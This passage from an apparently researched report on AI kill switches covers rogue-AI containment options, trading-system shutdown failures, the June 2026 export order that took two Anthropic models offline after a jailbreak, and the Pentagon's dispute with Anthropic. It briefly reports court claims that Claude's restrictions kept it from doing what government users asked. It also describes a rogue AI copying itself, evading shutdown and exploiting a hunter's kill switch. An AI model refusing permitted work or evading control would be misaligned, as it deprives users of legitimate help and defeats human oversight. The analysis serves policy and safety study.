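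Another option is to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from copying itself further or coordinating its copies. He considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** The internet's root servers help to turn website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable approach. Even so, stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
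- **Physical connections.** Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks disconnecting them all is infeasible, although disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

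At best, any of these would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find the remaining copies without the internet, and its loss would also disrupt hospitals, banks and traffic systems.

The last option is to send other AI tools after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter under strict human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but a hunter without them might become a second rogue AI. A hunter would have one advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centers while its opponent scavenged for computing power. Ideally, Vermeer would build a kill switch into the vermin so that people could remove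 them afterwards, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and use it first.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable response once a dangerous AI has spread worldwide. He therefore puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with other countries beforehand.

### Kill switches in financial trading

Stock markets offer a more ordinary test, because regulators have long required trading firms to control fast automated systems. In the best-known failure, on August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software ran for about 45 minutes and lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Knight first estimated the total loss at about $440 million, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later put it at more than $460 million.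 The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains that the error began when a technician missed one of eight servers while installing Knight's new code. That server still had an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once activated the old function, so when customers' orders arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran the old function instead of the new code.

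The old program divided a large order into many small ones. It had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the software without retesting the old program, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but SEC investigators found that the firm did not act on them. The messages were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit and wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders.

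Knight had no procedure for halting the order software, so technicians tried to diagnose the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse. It would have been much safer to cut the connection to the exchanges first and look for the cause afterwards. If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million.

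The main requirements of the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, had been in force since July 2011. Brokers had to maintain controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and their chief executives had to certify those controls every year. Knight's compliance staff listed the company's existing controls, confirmed that each worked, and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but hadn't asked what would happen if the order software itself failed. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the system that nearly ruined it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the error had cost it.

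A regulator of AI shutdowns should probably worry that a company could have a working switch for its main public service, pass an inspection, and still have no way to stop an internal tool or a forgotten older version. The law firm WilmerHale drew a similar lesson for other brokers in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, where its recommendations included controls to halt a system that behaves aberrantly.

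The EU wrote the switch into law more explicitly. Since January 2018, its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means they must be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues they use. They must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The rule could have prevented further trades by Knight, though it wouldn't have recovered money from those already completed.

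There is little evidence that these rules work, partly because an algorithm that a firm stops in its first second rarely makes the news. One of the better-documented cases is from London, where the UK kept the EU rule after leaving the bloc. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion instead. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Citi's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order.

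The automatic limits and the cancellation together stopped nearly all of the accidental order. But the controls still let through an order thousands of times larger than the trader wanted, and the completed sales contributed to a sudden fall in European share prices. UK regulators fined Citi almost £62 million for its weak controls. The case is decent evidence that being able to cancel limits the damage, and stronger evidence that a firm can have the required controls and still set them badly.

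The comparison with AI has limits. Every order on an exchange passes through a broker that the exchange knows, so there is always a connection to cut, but an open-weight model needs no such connection. A trading limit is also a number that software can check in a fraction of a second, and nobody has an equivalent number for deception or help with a weapon. Owners have a strong reason to stop a runaway trading program because it costs them money every minute, whereas a misbehaving AI may harm strangers while its owner continues to earn from it. Knight failed to stop its software even with its own survival at stake, so it would be unwise to expect a company with less to lose to act faster.

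### Hospitals, power grids and security teams

A switch that works can also do harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organizations to plan for one. Many would find planning hard because they don't know how much they depend on a particular model. The lawyer Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that companies, especially large ones, don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI features in their software. A hospital, for example, might discover that its appointment system relied on a model only when the system stopped working.

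The damage from a shutdown depends on what the model was doing. Hospital staff can write their own letters if they lose a model that drafts them, but if nurses rely on it to spot patients who are getting worse, patients could die after a sudden stop, especially if the hospital has cut staff since installing it. A grid operator that uses AI to forecast demand can fall back on older methods for a while, but it would be in serious trouble if the AI controlled equipment and nobody remembered how to do so by hand. If attackers are misusing a model and the developer shuts it down for everyone, security teams that use the same model to sort through alerts lose it during the attack, while the attackers may already have switched to an open-weight model.

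An accident in 2024 gives some idea of how much disruption shutting off a widely used AI model could cause. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Customers of a hosted AI model would probably recover faster, since their computers would still work and the developer could restore the service centrally, but they could still face days of missed appointments and unfinished work.

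Officials can roughly weigh these costs. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a hosted model is helping with an attack that would cause $2 billion in damage. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the attack, its expected benefit is $200 million. If the attackers could probably carry out the attack with another model, and a shutdown would prevent only a quarter of the damage, the expected benefit falls to $50 million. A shutdown that cost customers $20 million a day would be worth it for up to ten days in the first case but only two and a half in the second.

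The numbers are invented, and no one should value patients' lives this casually. But the example shows that a model's danger doesn't by itself justify shutting it down. The benefit also depends on how much of that danger the shutdown would remove, which is easy to forget in an emergency. Officials who can't reach most of the copies should be more reluctant to disrupt hospitals by stopping the rest. Suspending the attackers' accounts would do far less harm, if anyone could identify those accounts.

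### Where a duty to build would help

A mandated switch would help most with agents and machines that nobody can currently stop. In the incidents Perez studied, there was usually no technical means of stopping these systems. A law aimed at large model providers would only partly fill this gap, because the companies that run agents control the agents' tools and credentials. McEachran describes another US bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling agents. A switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know the agent is there, and one of the bill's supporters, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents in US networks or verify who built them.

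A mandated switch would also help with a frontier model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers. Most developers could stop such a model anyway, but a legal duty could make them agree on shutdown procedures with their cloud partners and include internal systems. The benefit would depend heavily on testing, because Knight's history suggests that a company can sincerely believe it has complied without ever having considered the failure it is about to face.

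A mandated switch would help less against people misusing a hosted model. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a provider can block these users' network addresses or restrict their access. Providers already suspend customers, so the law would mainly affect any company that had neglected to prepare.

A legal duty to build a kill switch does almost nothing about a published or stolen model running on someone else's machines, or about a foreign company beyond the law's reach. Securing weights and testing models before publishing them are more useful in those cases, because both happen while someone still has control. A switch also doesn't help much when the harm is done before anyone can use it, such as when a model has already explained how to make a weapon or an agent has transferred a company's savings. Limits set in advance can help in some of these cases. If the furniture maker's agent could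 spend no more than $5,000 a day, forged invoices could cost the company at most $10,000 over a weekend, even if nobody looked at the alerts until Monday.

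## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government used export-control law because it had no kill-switch law. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. The department lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

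### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use the model to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with filters that blocked harmful cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones.

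Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, and that he had first mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026) report instead, in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

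The two sides also disagree about the next morning, June 12. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but a person close to the company said officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Amodei defended the safeguards in three calls with senior officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

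Some later accounts confuse the phone call with the letter. For example, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes the 90-minute deadline to the written order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order was in writing and arrived at 5:21 p.m. The government gave the company its evidence of a jailbreak only verbally, however.

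The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a license before letting any foreign national use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to a Canadian programmer in Toronto and an Indian programmer on a work visa in Seattle.

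Anthropic withdrew the models less than five hours after the letter arrived. Both were still running when the 90 minutes ended, so Anthropic seems to have acted because of the threatened penalties, after persuasion had failed. But Anthropic is a US company that obeyed at once, and it and its cloud partners ran every authorized copy. A company that went to court first might have taken much longer.

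The order named only foreigners, so on paper Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but a US official's account suggests that the government wanted the two models offline for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the official says Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

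### Export controls and the "is informed" letter

The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, a transfer can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an engineer from India who is on a work visa, the company has exported those designs to India.

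A new export rule normally goes through a period of public comment. BIS can avoid the delay by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented because it restricted access by foreigners everywhere.

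The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power to impose interim controls, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

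The second ground does not explain the order's breadth well. A risk that Chinese military intelligence might use Fable 5 could justify restrictions on China, and perhaps on countries through which China might obtain access, but it is a much weaker reason to require a license for every Canadian or French user.

A more basic dispute is whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as a service that its rules don't cover, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, although lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably already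 has.

The deemed-export rule raises the same problem for foreigners inside the United States, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. BIS has explained that being able to access a technology counts as a release only if the access reveals the technology. The essay compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

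The department could reply in two ways. First, it could point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If a Chinese lab can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the model begins to resemble access to the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a second reply, that some individual answers could be controlled technology. For example, working instructions for breaking into a power company might be information needed to use equipment that the rules already control. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. And if Anthropic's filters stopped dangerous answers from reaching users, a ban on all foreign access would be hard to justify on this theory.

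The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". No court ruled on the question. Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

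### A cyber weapon or a routine code review?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that someone could jailbreak Fable 5. Rozenshtein quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof".

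Anthropic described a much smaller finding. It said on the night of the order that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

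The company was testing its own product while losing business, so the results deserve some caution, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

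The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different questions. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. Officials were also worried about what else Fable 5 might do if its safeguards failed. One told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. If someone had turned the narrow jailbreak into a general one, attackers could have gained abilities that GPT-5.5 did not offer. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a general jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, though it expected somebody eventually would. Whether the June 12 shutdown was wrongful or needed depends largely on how likely it was that someone would find a general jailbreak in the following weeks, and neither side has published an estimate.

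The alleged refusal is also difficult to judge. Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to agree on the eventual remedy, a newly trained filter that nobody could have produced in 90 minutes. Anthropic could have paused access in that time, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the problem or pausing would have avoided the order. But pausing would have meant withdrawing a product from the whole public because of a threat that officials would not describe.

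Officials may have had other reasons for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the administration suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, describe earlier friction over about 50 organizations that Anthropic had added to an approved list of 111 Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

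The company was also fighting the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk. A judge found that designation illegal in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

Anthropic says the government had approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, an administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so officials who approved the release should have expected some. The company and the government seem not to have agreed beforehand on how bad a jailbreak would have to be before the model was taken offline.

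### Customers, security teams, allies and staff

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", though far fewer may have used it in the three days before it went offline. Its other models kept working, so most customers could switch to an older one. Legion, which had employees in Canada, could not easily do without Fable 5 and told the court that the damage to its business was existential. Many customers would have had little recourse under their contracts. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day outage is longer than the brief failures for which vendors usually offer credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel.

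Security teams lost Mythos 5, the version made for them, for two weeks or more. Its partners had been using this family of models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Any flaws they would have fixed in late June stayed open longer, but it is hard to say how many there were. Ordinary criminals probably lost less. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had just used a less capable Claude model to run a complete ransomware attack on a test machine.

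Allied governments lost access on the same terms as hostile ones. The order changed less for users in China than for allies, because Anthropic already barred users in China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allies were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

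The US government had the same worry about its own suppliers. A week before the order, the president directed national security agencies in a memorandum to ensure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable AI that US forces depend on. The Commerce Department then required Anthropic to cut off other countries' governments without consulting them.

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, both in the United States and abroad. Axios reported that many foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, without giving a number. Permanent residents and naturalized citizens could legally have kept using them. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

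### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, they wanted to show that the problem was already solved, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the first changes inadequate. Anthropic made further changes, and the agency heads gradually approved them.

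Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, was the first to ease the restrictions. It removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the version with few safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version with many. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

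On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. It also said the department could restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for restoring it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

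Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 but still had to restore it separately on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic says the model's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Many Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for access. The main services came back within about a day of Anthropic getting permission, so almost all of the delay came from negotiating that permission.

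While the models were still offline, four members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had. The four included two Republicans and Lieu, a Democrat.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. So the government could block access to a model with less internal review than it would normally give to a request for access. Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). Any evaluation of Amazon's particular jailbreak must have been quick, because the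 demand to take the models down came less than a day after Jassy's call to Bessent.

On the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its own. The difference might reflect the models, the timing or the companies' relations with the White House, but two cases are too few to tell. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process that Trump had set up on June 2. The executive order creating that process had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

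In September, Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. He replied that the government trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side."

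## How could shutdown controls be abused?

Officials could abuse a shutdown power by punishing a company they dislike, sparing one they favor, silencing speech, extracting concessions or cutting off another country. Attackers and employees could also misuse the controls directly. People have abused related powers and technologies in similar ways, but nobody has shown that a government ordered an AI shutdown for any of these purposes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the closest case, but the motives behind it are still disputed.

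| Possible abuse | Closest event so far | What people fear with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a company | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, and courts disagree about why | An order to stop a critic's models |
| Sparing a company | President Trump put off enforcing the TikTok ban in 2025 | Officials ignoring an ally's dangerous model |
| Silencing speech | At least 313 internet shutdowns in 2025 | Loss of AI services during protests or elections |
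| Threatening without an order | The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 | Companies giving in privately |
| Pressing another country | The US suspended Ukraine's access to some satellite images in 2025 | Sudden loss of AI in foreign hospitals or armies |
| Attack from outside | Hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems in 2022 | Attackers switching off a widely used model |
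| Misuse by an insider | A Twitter worker deactivated Trump's account in 2017 | An employee stopping a model out of spite |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can hurt an AI company without the power to shut down its models, because it is a very large customer. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

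The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

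Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department described a much narrower measure in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor who had read only Hegseth's post might already have dropped Anthropic entirely. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

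Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, complained among other things of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials also later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin found this conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

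The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority held that a supplier's good intentions made no difference. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deception and subversion, and that a company openly enforcing its terms had done neither.

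Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the judges disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case.

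The government's best defense is that a buyer has the right to reject a product whose terms it dislikes. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But that right doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should have to drop it from civilian work. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Lin blocked the wider bans.

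A shutdown power would make this kind of dispute much more dangerous for a company. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to everyone else while it fought the Pentagon in court. An order to stop inference would have cut off all its customers, and many might have moved to a competitor before a judge ruled.

### Could a vendor switch off the military's AI?

The Pentagon argued that the real danger was a company's power over the government. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behavior, during military operations. He was partly reacting to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

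The evidence for a remote switch is weak. Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

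The D.C. Circuit's majority had a broader concern. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A model trained to refuse certain tasks might also stop during an operation without anyone pressing a switch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the opinion mentioned several times Claude's restrictions had kept it from doing what government users asked. The government's lawyers repeatedly raised one of these incidents before Lin. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

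At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The concern is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models rather than to exclude only Anthropic's.

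A badly designed kill switch mandate could create the dependence on developers that the Pentagon feared. If the law required developers to keep a remote switch for every copy of a model, including those on military computers, a developer could disable systems that soldiers were relying on. Giving the switch to whoever runs each copy would avoid this, but the developer then couldn't shut the model down if the military misused it.

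### Sparing a favored company

An official can also abuse the power to order a shutdown by declining to use it. This is hard to detect because nothing happens, and the official can nearly always say that the evidence was too weak.

The handling of TikTok gives some idea of how such abuse might work. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business by January 19, 2025, or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for about half a day. Trump, who had credited the app with helping him win over young voters, took office on January 20 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until investors completed a deal a year later.

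Trump's supporters could reply that the delay saved a service with about 170 million American users and allowed time for a sale. The delay doesn't prove favoritism, but it does suggest that a president can leave a shutdown law unenforced for a year, even after Congress has passed it with large majorities and the Supreme Court has upheld it. Officials might be tempted to overlook a dangerous AI model if its maker was a political donor or an important military supplier. There is no documented case of this yet.

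### Internet shutdowns

Internet shutdowns provide the best record of governments abusing an off switch. The digital-rights group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. The researchers combine technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, so they probably miss some cases, and they revise earlier years as new evidence arrives.

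The researchers also classify each shutdown by what was happening at the time. Armed conflict accounted for 125 and protests for 64. In January 2025, for example, military forces in Myanmar cut phone and internet services in the township of Tamu during air strikes on nearby towns. An aid worker said people had learned to run for shelter whenever the signal dropped. The researchers linked 70 of the year's shutdowns to grave human rights abuses, such as killings or torture in the same area and period.

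When governments explain shutdowns, they tend to give more respectable reasons. Access Now (2026) reports that authorities in Eastern Europe and Central Asia often cited national security, and that Russia's disruptions were partly tied to alleged drone threats. Some governments cut connections during school exams to prevent cheating. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns.

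A count of shutdowns can mislead because it gives a blocked messaging app the same weight as a national blackout. The Internet Society (2026) also measures duration, and finds that China spent the most days under a shutdown between 2019 and 2025 because of a single very long case. It also finds that deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to tell from accidental ones. Even so, the two records leave little doubt that governments use this power often, and frequently when people most need information.

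Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown is probably the most famous. Just after midnight on January 28, before a day of mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the country's main providers withdrew nearly all the routes by which other networks could reach them. Most of Egypt was offline within half an hour. Vodafone said Egyptian law allowed the authorities to order mobile operators to suspend service, and that it had to obey. Connections returned on February 2. The OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million.

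Mubarak resigned on February 11 despite the blackout. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour later argued that it had helped spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening. The government also used its power over the networks to spread its own message as well as to silence others. Vodafone complained that the authorities had made mobile operators send pro-government text messages.

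### What carries over to AI services

Egypt's government needed only a few companies to cooperate when it cut off internet access in 2011, and a government that wanted to stop the leading hosted AI models would also need only a few. Officials could also cite an emergency that outsiders couldn't verify. If millions of people got their news or legal advice from an AI service, losing it before an election could do real harm.

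Shutting down AI would usually be a poor way to silence a population. People who lose access to a chatbot can still phone each other, read the news and organize a march. A government that wanted to silence them would achieve more by cutting off the internet, which many governments can already do and which would also block most hosted chatbots. Someone with an open-weight model on a laptop could keep using it during either kind of shutdown.

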